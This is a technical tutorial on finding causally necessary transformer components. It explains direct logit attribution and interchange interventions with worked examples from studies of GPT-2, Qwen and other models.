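# Direct Logit Attribution and Interchange Intervention: Finding the Causally Necessary Components of a Transformer

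## What components write, and what it means for one to be necessary

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its output. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, researchers most often test attention heads and feed-forward layers (MLP layers, for "multi-layer perceptron"), both called components here. Researchers often claim that a component is necessary for some behaviour, for example that a model refuses certain questions because of one head in its seventeenth layer. Such claims usually rest on one of two measurements. Direct logit attribution (DLA) projects a component's output vector onto the direction separating the scores of two rival answers, with the scale of the model's final normalisation held fixed. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces a component's activation (the numbers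 it computes) on one prompt with its activation on another prompt and reruns the rest of the model.

DLA and intervention can give very different results for the same head. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, comes to refuse politically sensitive questions. In a DLA ranking of the model's 1,152 attention heads over 120 pairs of sensitive and matched harmless prompts, L17.H17 (layer 17, head 17) came 292nd and supplied less than 1% of the total, so screening by DLA alone would have excluded it. Yet when Frank swapped activations within the pairs for ten candidate heads, L17.H17 had the strongest combined result. Conversely, removing heads that rank high on DLA can have little effect. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. When they removed the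 three heads that contributed most directly to the right answer, the model's preference for that answer fell by only 5%.

Both measurements work, but they capture different routes by which a component can influence the output. Understanding these routes requires knowing how a transformer turns words into scores.

### From tokens to logits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. It first looks up an embedding for each input token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every component adds its output. Researchers call this addition "writing" to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the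 stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, with no processing of its own.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. If $z^{l}$ is the stream at some position after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the summed output of that layer's heads and $m^{l}$ the output of its MLP layer, then

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes a weighted average of the residual stream at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer processes each position separately. Programmers usually implement a layer's heads as a single block with one shared output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as running each head separately and adding the results.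 We can therefore refer to the output of an individual head, such as head 7.

After the last layer the model normalises the stream, which brings the vector to a standard size, and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. The product is one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. For models that use the simple variety of normalisation called RMSNorm, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step as

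$$\text{logits} = \frac{z^{L}}{\sigma(z^{L})}\, G\, W_U,$$

where $z^{L}$ is the stream after the last layer, $\sigma$ measures its overall size, $G$ holds learned scaling factors and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Hold $\sigma$ fixed and the logits become a plain sum with one term for each component, plus one for the embedding. In a real run $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, so a change in one component's output slightly rescales everybody else's term.

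### One sentence and one number

The standard test case is the indirect-object task, which Wang and colleagues introduced. GPT-2 small receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A correct procedure has to find the names, establish that John occurs twice, discard John, and output the remaining name. Only the last step outputs "Mary". A component that detects the repetition of "John" is necessary, but it could do this without adding anything to the residual stream that favours "Mary" over "John".

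Researchers measure the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 means that the model gives Mary about 35 times the probability of John. The correct name (Mary in this example) had a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences. Its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns some probability to every other word in the vocabulary.

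In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to the alternatives for two reasons. First, a component that only makes names more likely raises the logits for Mary and John together, so it doesn't affect the difference. Second, the difference is nearly linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to it does so whatever the other components are doing. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. One weakness is that the difference grows whether Mary's logit rises or John's falls, but looking at the two logits separately shows which happened.

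### Direct, indirect and total effects

The terms "total effect", "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains them with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect is the whole difference it makes, including through the aspirin. Its direct effect is the difference it would make if every patient took the same amount of aspirin as before. Its indirect effect is the difference it would make to withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken if they had received the drug.

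In a transformer the component takes the place of the drug, and everything computed after it takes the place of the aspirin. Let $c$ be the component's activation on a prompt and $c'$ a replacement. Let $m$ be the state of all later components in the ordinary run, $m'$ their state once they have responded to $c'$, and $Y$ the logit difference. Then

- total effect: $Y(c', m') - Y(c, m)$
- direct effect: $Y(c', m) - Y(c, m)$
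- indirect effect: $Y(c, m') - Y(c, m)$

Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, and he gives an example of how they can fail to in other systems. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Treatment cures the patient, so the total effect is a full recovery. Giving the drug while keeping aspirin at its untreated level of zero does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone is useless, giving it without the drug also does nothing, so the indirect effect is zero too. Transformers are full of such interactions because attention weights, MLP layers and normalisation are all nonlinear, so subtracting a head's direct effect from its total effect is not guaranteed to give its exact indirect effect.

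Pearl notes that researchers can rarely test the same person both with and without treatment. This comparison is easier to make in a transformer, because anyone with the model's weights can run the same prompt as often as they like, changing one activation each time.

DLA measures a component's direct effect on the logits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that passing a vector through the unembedding measures its direct effect on the output, while finding its indirect effect requires an intervention. An interchange intervention that lets all later components respond measures the total effect. The direct and total effects differ widely because the model computes its prediction from the final token position, so only what components add at that position can affect the logits directly. Activity at the second "John" affects the prediction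 only if a later head carries it forward. McGrath and colleagues compared a direct measure with a total one across a 7-billion-parameter model and found that they disagreed in most layers.

### Four claims that sound alike

"This head does the task" can mean at least four things: the head writes the answer, the behaviour fails without it, it can produce the behaviour by itself, or it is the only component that can. Direct logit attribution (DLA) bears on the first. To test the second and third, researchers use a base prompt that elicits the behaviour and a counterfactual prompt, a near-copy that either doesn't elicit it or calls for a different answer. In a necessity test, or noising, they run the base prompt but replace the component's activation with the one from the counterfactual prompt, then measure how much of the behaviour is lost. In a sufficiency test, or denoising, they run the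 counterfactual prompt with the component's activation from the base prompt and measure how much of the behaviour appears.

Heimersheim and Nanda insist that these tests are no mirror images, and they use a toy circuit to show why. Components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. In one version C needs both inputs (an AND gate). In the other, either input will do (an OR gate). Working through the cases gives this:

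| Component | Writes the answer | Behaviour fails without it | Produces the behaviour by itself | Is the only one that can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, AND gate | no | yes | no | no |
| C, AND gate | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A or B, OR gate | no | no | yes | no |
| C, OR gate | yes | yes | yes | no |

Running only necessity tests on the OR circuit, or only sufficiency tests on the AND circuit, would lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that A and B do nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that noising recovers AND gates completely and OR gates incompletely, that denoising does the reverse, and that both recover gates whose inputs add up.

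A sufficiency test shows only that a component can restore the behaviour within the full model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. But it prescribes the test above, in which the rest of the model is also active and running on the counterfactual prompt. That test is much easier to pass than one in which only the component is active. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) more carefully describes recovery in its own swaps as "an effect of replacement within the full model", which does not prove that the chosen heads could do the job alone.

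Uniqueness is even harder to establish, because it requires ruling out every alternative route. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list treating sufficiency as necessity and "a circuit" as "the circuit" among the common gaps between evidence and claim. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They also hold that a component is necessary if the output for a particular input would have been different without it, and that average effects over many prompts do not establish this. This is easier to test in a transformer than it sounds, since one can rerun the same input with the component replaced, but the rerun cannot determine what "without the component" should mean.

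Showing that a component is necessary also doesn't show what it contributes. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found a set of five heads in a Qwen model whose removal lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time sums by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt positions reversed 82% of this drop. The model needed this head, but the head carried something broad about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. When Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338.

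### Necessary relative to what

Removing a component from a running transformer means replacing its output, because later layers need a vector as input, and the result depends on the replacement. The crudest choice is a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average value, so they used averages instead. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every indirect-object sentence repeats a name and an average over those would have preserved the signal that a name is repeated. A head that only signals repetition could look necessary with the average they chose but dispensable with an average over indirect-object sentences.

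The choice of prompts matters in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts picks out components that track which politician is named. Components that make the model answer with a country behave the same on both prompts, so swapping their activations changes nothing, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that they are unnecessary.

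Whether a component counts as necessary also depends on the endpoint, the quantity used to measure the loss. Suppose that replacing some head lowers the logit difference on a typical indirect-object sentence from 3.56 to 2.56. The odds in favour of Mary drop from about 35 to 1 to about 13 to 1. That is a substantial loss, but Mary still scores higher, so the replacement has no effect if the endpoint is only which name wins. The baseline also depends on the endpoint. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, far below the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues, who checked only whether the right name outscored the wrong one.

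Finally, the textbook definition of a necessary component is all-or-nothing (removing it makes the behaviour disappear), but the measured effects come in degrees. Frank measured the likelihood that Qwen3-8B assigns to the harmless prompt's continuation, which is lower after the sensitive prompt than after the harmless one. Giving L17.H17 its harmless-prompt activation during the sensitive prompt closed an average of 1.13% of that gap over the 120 pairs. The reverse swap shifted the likelihood by 0.34% of the gap. This is a respectable finding about a head that DLA ranks 292nd, provided it is stated with the replacement activation, prompts and endpoint used, but it falls far short of showing that the model would stop refusing without the head.

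## How to compute direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers, to show which tokens score highest at that depth. A year later, Elhage and colleagues used the same linear structure but argued that the stream isn't the fundamental object to study. They connected each part of the sum that makes up the stream to the logits separately.

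A single ordinary run per prompt is enough to score every component in the model. The steps are:

1. Choose the answer token and the rival token, for example "Mary" and "John".
2. Subtract the rival's unembedding vector from the answer's.
3. Run the model and save every component's output at the final token position.
4. Apply the final normalisation to each output, using the scale of the full residual stream.
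5. Take the dot product of each result with the difference vector.
6. Repeat for many prompts and average.

### The difference vector

Let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$, so that the token's logit is the dot product of $u_t$ with the normalised stream. The logit difference is then the dot product of the normalised stream with

$$d = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}.$$

Anything that raises all logits equally cancels out of this difference, so *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) subtracts the vocabulary's average unembedding vector when it attributes a single logit but not when it attributes a logit difference. The softmax denominator also cancels, so the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. This difference is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a component that adds 1 nat multiplies the odds of Mary over John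 by about 2.7. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out that the contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities.

Direct logit attribution can use a set of tokens instead of a single one. A model can begin a refusal with many different words, so Frank averaged the unembedding vectors of a fixed set of refusal tokens. He then subtracted the unembedding vector of the first meaningful token in the model's answer to the matched harmless prompt. Averaging the vectors averages the logits, but the average logit doesn't measure the probability of a refusal. If one refusal token has a very high logit and the others have low ones, the average can be low even though the model is about to refuse.

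### Saving the outputs

Most code stores a head's result before it is multiplied by the layer's output matrix, so the researcher first has to multiply it by that head's slice of the matrix. An MLP layer's output doesn't need this step. The token embedding gets its own term, as does any constant bias vector that a layer adds, since the bias belongs to no particular head.

The same calculation works for any units whose outputs add up. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, applied it to the choice between verb forms such as "has" and "have" in Google's Gemma 2B. MLP layer 13 made an especially large direct contribution, so they split it into its neurons and found that a single neuron dominated. The neuron pushes the output toward plural verbs when its activation is positive and toward singular verbs when it is negative. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026)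 instead splits the difference vector into directions that represent features, so that each component's score breaks into one number per feature plus a remainder.

### Freezing the scale

The final normalisation is the only awkward step. Let $z$ be the full residual stream after the last layer, $x_c$ the output of component $c$, $D$ the number of entries in each vector, and $\gamma$ the learned scaling factors, which multiply the entries one by one ($\odot$). The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For a model with RMSNorm, the score is

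$$\text{DLA}_c = \frac{(\gamma \odot x_c)\cdot d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_j z_j^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

LayerNorm, the variety in GPT-2, also subtracts a vector's average entry. With a bar for that average, the score becomes

$$\text{DLA}_c = \frac{\big(\gamma \odot (x_c - \bar{x}_c)\big)\cdot d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_j (z_j-\bar{z})^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

LayerNorm usually adds a learned bias vector as well. Its dot product with $d$ is one more constant in the sum.

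The numerator is computed from the component alone and the denominator from the whole stream. Elhage and colleagues explain why this is valid. Subtracting the average and multiplying by $\gamma$ are fixed linear operations, so applying them to each part and adding the results is the same as applying them to the whole. Only the division by the vector's size depends on all the parts together, and since every part is divided by the same number, the parts still add up to the whole.

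Normalising each component separately is a natural mistake, because it means calling the model's own normalisation function on each output. But this divides each output by its own size rather than by the size of the full residual stream, so a small output looks as large as a big one and the contributions no longer sum to the logit.

A toy model with four-entry vectors shows the difference. Let the unembedding vector of "Mary" be $(2, 0, 0, 1)$ and that of "John" be $(0, 1, 1, 1)$, so that $d = (2, -1, -1, 0)$. The model uses RMSNorm with every scaling factor equal to 1 and $\epsilon$ equal to 0. Its final stream is $(5, 3, 1, 1)$. The squares of these entries sum to 36, so the scale is $\sqrt{36/4} = 3$.

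| Part | Output | Dot product with $d$ | DLA (divided by 3) | Divided by its own scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (4, 0, −1, 0) | 9 | 3 | 4.37 |
| Head B | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −3 | −1 | −4.24 |
| MLP layer | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | (5, 3, 1, 1) | 6 | 2 | 0.12 |

The model's actual logits are 11/3 for Mary and 5/3 for John. The difference is 2, which matches the total of the DLA column. Normalising each component separately makes head B look almost as strong as head A, although head B's output is only about a third as large, and gives a total of 0.12 instead of 2.

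Freezing the scale is still a convention. Suppose every part of the toy model doubled its output. The frozen-scale scores would double and add up to 4, but the real normalisation would divide by 6 instead of 3, so the logit difference would stay at 2. *IG-Lens* avoids the frozen scale by integrating through the normalisation, but the calculation is more complicated.

Published formulas often leave out the normalisation. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's formula has no normalisation term, and Wendler's short note *Direct logit attribution* (2024) omits it for simplicity. Leaving out the division multiplies every score on a prompt by the same factor, so the ranking on that prompt does not change, but an average over prompts gives extra weight to those with a large final stream. Leaving out $\gamma$ is worse because $\gamma$ scales some entries more than others, so omitting it can change the ranking.

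### Raw values and contrasts

A component's raw score includes whatever it writes regardless of the prompt. If an MLP layer always pushes the output towards "Mary" because the name is common in the training data, its raw score is high on sentences where Mary is the right answer, even though it does not help determine who received the drink. Subtracting the component's score on a counterfactual prompt removes this constant part. Frank's ranking does this by subtracting the score on the matched harmless prompt from the score on the sensitive one, using the same difference vector for both.

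*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of models that use a word after being told not to, gives a good example of constant writing. The feed-forward layers raised the forbidden word's logit at every late layer, both when the model obeyed and when it failed. Only the size of the increase differed between the two outcomes, so the layers' raw scores would overstate their role in the failures.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports both versions for one task. Qwen3-4B reads twelve sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" and has to label a thirteenth. The second column below gives each part's average contribution to the right label's lead over the wrong one, in nats. The third shows how much that contribution changes on a matched prompt where the other label is correct.

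| Part of the model | Raw contribution | Change on the matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Late MLP layers | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Attention in layers 30–35 dominates both the raw scores and the contrast between prompts. The contrast is most informative for the MLP layers. Their raw score of −0.11 could come from a constant bias toward one label, but it becomes +0.14 on the matched prompt, so they push against whichever label the rest of the model promotes.

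The contrast is usually the better choice for a claim about necessity, because it measures the direct part of the change that an interchange intervention makes. The raw score corresponds to replacing the output with zeros. However, the two prompts have different final scales, so a component that writes the same vector on both can still have a nonzero contrast. For example, if its dot product is 9 and the scales are 3 and 3.6, it scores 3 and 2.5, which gives a contrast of 0.5. Using the base prompt's scale for both outputs removes this artefact.

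### Signed and absolute totals

In the toy model, head A contributes 3 to a total attribution of 2, or 150%. It contributes 75% of the sum of absolute contributions, which is 4. Both figures are correct, so a head's percentage of the attribution means little without the denominator.

In real models the gap is enormous. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, scored single neurons and single channels of attention heads, 46,080 units in all, in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. He then counted how many of the highest-scoring units it takes to reach 90% of the total for a typical prediction:

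| Total | Units needed |
|---|---|
| Net (positive minus negative) | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 23,971 |

The counts differ so much because most of the contributions cancel. Across the 18 models Oskin measured, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. In the model in the table, they added up to twenty times the net.

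Oskin concludes that a few dozen units carry a prediction and that the rest mostly keep the residual stream organised. The first claim needs care, because if the opposing contributions are twenty times the net, the supporting ones are about twenty-one times the net, and the 53 units supply only around 4% of that support. They reach 90% of the net because nearly everything else cancels out. Removal tests still favour the signed ranking over the absolute one. When Oskin removed the top 64 units, the ratio of the fall in the predicted token's logit to the average change across the rest of the vocabulary was 5.5 for the signed ranking and 3.2 for the absolute one. The absolute ranking includes units that strongly lower the predicted token's logit, so removing them can raise it.

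A search for components that a behaviour needs should therefore start from the signed ranking. The absolute ranking is useful for finding components that suppress a behaviour. Gao and Gao found 24 such heads, which lower the logit of the label the model saw most recently. Removing all 24 nearly tripled the correct label's average lead.

The score also depends on whether you average before or after taking absolute values. Suppose a head favours whichever name comes first in the sentence, and the right answer comes first in half of the sentences. The head might add 1 nat on those and subtract 1 nat on the others. Averaging first gives it a score of 0, while taking absolute values first gives it a score of 1. Frank averaged first for the main ranking, so heads that push consistently in one direction rank higher.

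### The choice of rival

The choice of rival token affects what the score measures. If the rival is "the" instead of "John", a component that only makes names in general more likely also gets a positive score.

Frank audited how much the choice of target matters for refusal in Qwen3-8B by ranking all the heads under four definitions of the target. Three definitions took the rival token from the model's own response to the matched prompt. Their rankings were nearly identical, with rank correlations of 0.994 to 0.997 and the same top five heads. The fourth used the word "The" as the rival on every prompt. Its ranking still correlated with the others at 0.982 to 0.986, but it shared only two of its top five heads with them (a Jaccard overlap of 0.25).

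A high correlation over 1,152 heads mostly reflects the order of heads that nobody will test. Someone who plans to test the top five heads should compare the top five. Resampling the prompts won't reveal the problem, because every resample uses the same target.

The audit also strengthens one of Frank's main findings. L17.H17, the head with the strongest combined result in his activation swaps, ranked between 277th and 314th under all four definitions, so an unlucky choice of rival token doesn't explain its low DLA score. It ranked second when Frank instead projected head outputs onto the direction that separates sensitive from harmless prompts inside the model, and counted only heads up to layer 17. Because he changed both the direction and the set of competing heads, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

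### Checking that the parts add up

The scores of all components, plus the embedding and any bias terms, must add up to the logit difference that the model produced. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that applies the same method to models that grade answers, calls this comparison "the cleanest correctness check the library has" and runs it in its automated tests, where the sum should match to floating-point precision. Gao and Gao found a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B, about 7% of the average lead of 0.68. They ran the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits, which probably explains much of the error.

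If the sum is far too large, the model's architecture is often the cause. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen normalise the input of each block (a layer's attention heads or its MLP) and add the block's raw output to the stream. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 normalise each block's output before adding it, so code that collects the heads' raw outputs measures vectors that were never added to the stream.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, ran into this problem with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. He was projecting outputs onto a refusal direction partway through the model, but the same error arises at the logits. The parts added up to 3.05 times the true value, but the result passed his check because it only required a ratio of at least 0.90.

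The repair is to apply each block's normalisation to its parts, again with a frozen scale. If $a$ is the summed raw output of a layer's heads and $\gamma_a$ holds the scaling factors of the normalisation that follows, then what head $h$ really adds to the stream is

$$\frac{\gamma_a \odot x_h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_j a_j^2+\epsilon}}.$$

This correction reduced the ratio from 3.05 to 0.9999. It also raised the MLP layers' share of the contributions from 0.23 to 0.384, so dividing every score by 3.05 would not have worked. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. That rule works for large logit differences, but if the difference is only 0.1, an error of 0.045 would fail it even with nothing seriously wrong, so the absolute error is a better guide for such prompts.

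Some older designs, such as the original BERT, normalise the whole stream after each addition, so their final state isn't a plain sum of outputs and a correction isn't enough. *Every Component Is a Lookup* notes that such models require a different decomposition.

The check can pass even with a badly chosen rival, because the parts add up for any difference vector. It can also pass with swapped labels, because attributing head 3's output to head 4 and vice versa leaves the total unchanged.

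### Other scores with the same name

Some papers use the term "direct logit attribution" for a different measurement. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) describe it as patching out one component at a time and measuring the change in the logit. They studied a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. They patched out every component, then restored the components in order of score. For one operator, restoring the first 50 brought no improvement. They concluded that direct logit attribution mainly captures correlation.

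But their score measures a total effect, because later components respond to the intervention. The result is evidence against building circuits from single-component patching, but it isn't evidence about the projection described here. They also patched encoder components, which influence the logits only through a separate decoder, so projecting those components' outputs onto unembedding vectors would make little sense. A reader can usually tell the two methods apart by how the score is computed. Direct logit attribution multiplies a saved output by unembedding vectors, while patching requires another run with a changed activation.

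### An account of one run

A DLA score measures a component's contribution in the original run, which can differ from the effect of removing it. In the toy model, head A scores 3 out of a total of 2, so subtracting its score gives a logit difference of −1. Removing the head leaves a stream of $(1, 3, 2, 1)$, which has a scale of 1.94 instead of 3, and the actual difference is −1.55. The change in scale causes this error, since no other component changed its output. In a real model, later components also change their outputs when one is removed. When Oskin removed the highest-scoring units, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their scores.

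Frank therefore calls the score "not a causal effect", and Gao and Gao treat their decomposition as an accounting identity that cannot test whether a proposed circuit is faithful to the model. A score of 3 for head A means that its output favoured "Mary" over "John" by 3 nats at the scale the model used on that run. Another run is needed to find out what the model would have done if head A's output had been different.

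## How to run an interchange intervention

An interchange intervention provides the second run that direct logit attribution lacks, in which one component has its activation from another prompt.

Two groups introduced such swaps in 2020 for different purposes. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 that carry gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave a single neuron the value it has when the word is "man", so any change in the ratio had to come through that neuron. They also tested attention heads by swapping their attention weights rather than their outputs. In GPT-2 small, swapping ten heads had as much effect as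 swapping all 144.

Vig and colleagues call the result an indirect effect because they treat the changed word as the cause (the drug in Pearl's example) and the neuron as the mediator (the aspirin). If we treat the neuron as the cause instead, the same number is its total effect, because it includes everything later components do in response.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) tests whether a version of BERT uses a particular algorithm to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The algorithm finds the relation between the two words that differ and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". For example, "dancing" implies "moving", but "not moving" implies "not dancing". The interventions suggested that the model does use this algorithm on large parts of the dataset.

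*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $x+y$ at some location and then adds $z$. Given (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. If we rerun it on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation at that location with the one from (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis is right. The same kind of prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs. For networks that match the hypothesized algorithm only partly, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

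If the swap produced 11, the hypothesis would fail. But a researcher testing only whether the location matters would record a large effect, since the output moved from 6 to 11. The component swaps described here test only whether a location matters. They need no hypothesis about what a component computes, but a large effect doesn't reveal what the activation represents.

### The procedure

1. Write pairs of base and counterfactual prompts with the same number of tokens.
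2. Choose an endpoint and record it on both prompts.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt and save the component's activation at every position.
4. Run the base prompt, overwriting the component's activation at the chosen positions with the saved values.
5. Let every later component recompute its output, and record the endpoint again.
6. Repeat with the two prompts' roles exchanged, then for the other pairs and components.

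In many papers, "base" means the prompt that receives the activation and "source" means the prompt that supplies it, whichever direction the swap runs. With this usage, the base in a sufficiency test is the counterfactual prompt.

Step 4 doesn't affect earlier layers or the other heads in the same layer, because those heads read the stream as it was before the swapped head wrote to it. The layer's MLP does respond in most models, but not in models such as Pythia, where attention and the MLP read the same input in parallel. Swapping a head's result before or after the output matrix has the same effect, because that matrix is the same on both prompts. Every component needs its own run, which *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the method's main drawback.

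The two prompts should have the same number of tokens because the code copies activations by position number. If the counterfactual prompt has one extra token near the start, every later activation is copied one position off, and the model gets the activation for "went" in place of the one for "to". Vig and colleagues avoided this by using only professions that GPT-2 tokenizes as a single token. This left 169 professions, which gave 2,873 examples when combined with 17 sentence templates. Geiger and colleagues used a meaningless filler token so that "every baker" and "every angry baker" have the same number of tokens.

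When the two prompts differ in length, software often copies activations only up to the length of the shorter one. *reward-lens* does this, counting positions from the start. If the base prompt has 20 tokens and the counterfactual has 18, positions 19 and 20 keep their original activations. The model makes its prediction at position 20, so a head that acts only there would show no effect. Frank also swaps only at overlapping positions, so with natural prompts of this kind it's worth checking how many pairs differ in length.

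Two quick tests catch most coding errors. Replacing a component's activation with its own activation from the same prompt should leave the output unchanged. Replacing the entire residual stream after some layer, at every position, with the other prompt's residual stream should reproduce that prompt's output exactly, because the remaining layers have no other input.

### Necessity and sufficiency as numbers

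Let $x$ be the base prompt, $x'$ the counterfactual prompt and $Y$ the endpoint. Write $Y(x; h \leftarrow x')$ for the endpoint on the base prompt when component $h$ has its activation from the counterfactual prompt. Then

$$N_h = Y(x) - Y(x;\, h \leftarrow x') \qquad \text{(necessity)}$$

$$S_h = Y(x';\, h \leftarrow x) - Y(x') \qquad \text{(sufficiency)}$$

$$G = Y(x) - Y(x') \qquad \text{(baseline gap)}$$

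The shares $N_h/G$ and $S_h/G$ express each effect as a fraction of the difference between the two prompts. The endpoint has to stay the same throughout. If it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" on the original prompt, it must be the same subtraction on the counterfactual prompt, even when the right answer there is "John".

Suppose that the logit difference is 3.0 on the base prompt and −1.0 on the counterfactual, so the gap is 4.0. With the counterfactual activation in one head, the base prompt's difference falls to 2.0. With the base activation in the same head, the counterfactual's difference rises to −0.6. Then

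$$\frac{N_h}{G} = \frac{3.0-2.0}{4.0} = 25\%, \qquad \frac{S_h}{G} = \frac{-0.6-(-1.0)}{4.0} = 10\%.$$

Real heads often have unequal shares like these. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, Frank measured 8.45% necessity and 1.34% sufficiency for one head, while a head in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini had nearly equal shares of 3.37% and 3.31%. The shares of all components don't have to add up to 100%, because components interact. A share is negative when the swap moves the endpoint in the wrong direction.

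The order of averaging matters here too. If one pair has a gap of 4.0 and a loss of 0.4, and another has a gap of 0.1 and a loss of 0.1, the shares are 10% and 100%, which average to 55%. But the average loss divided by the average gap is 12%. Frank divides the averages, which prevents a pair with almost no gap from dominating the result. The faithfulness score that Arora and colleagues use for sets of components averages the shares instead, at least as they write it. With that formula, researchers need to remove pairs whose gap is close to zero before starting the analysis.

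A component late in the model can have a high sufficiency share even if it depends on earlier components, because its saved activation already contains their results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the counterfactual prompt consists of random words, restoring that neuron alone restores the answer, even though its saved activation depended on the head.

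### What to put in the component's place

A saved activation from a counterfactual prompt is only one possible replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared six replacements on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For every head and MLP layer, they measured how far each replacement moved the model's predictions from the original predictions.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Rank correlation with counterfactual swap | Optimised constant's damage as a share of this replacement's (median) |
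|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Does the model need the component to write anything? | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average over task prompts | Does it matter that the output varies between prompts? | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Activation from a random task prompt | What if the component carries information about another prompt? | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average over counterfactual prompts | What if it has its typical value when the key information is missing? | 0.833 | 31.7% |
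| Optimised constant | How well can the model do if the component carries no information about the prompt? | 0.907 | 100% |
| Activation from the matched counterfactual | Does the difference between these two prompts pass through the component? | 1 | 88.9% |

The differences arise because replacing a component's activation can harm the model's performance in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried about the prompt, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, a head's activation from a random prompt might indicate that "Alice" is the repeated name. Later components would then use that false information, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

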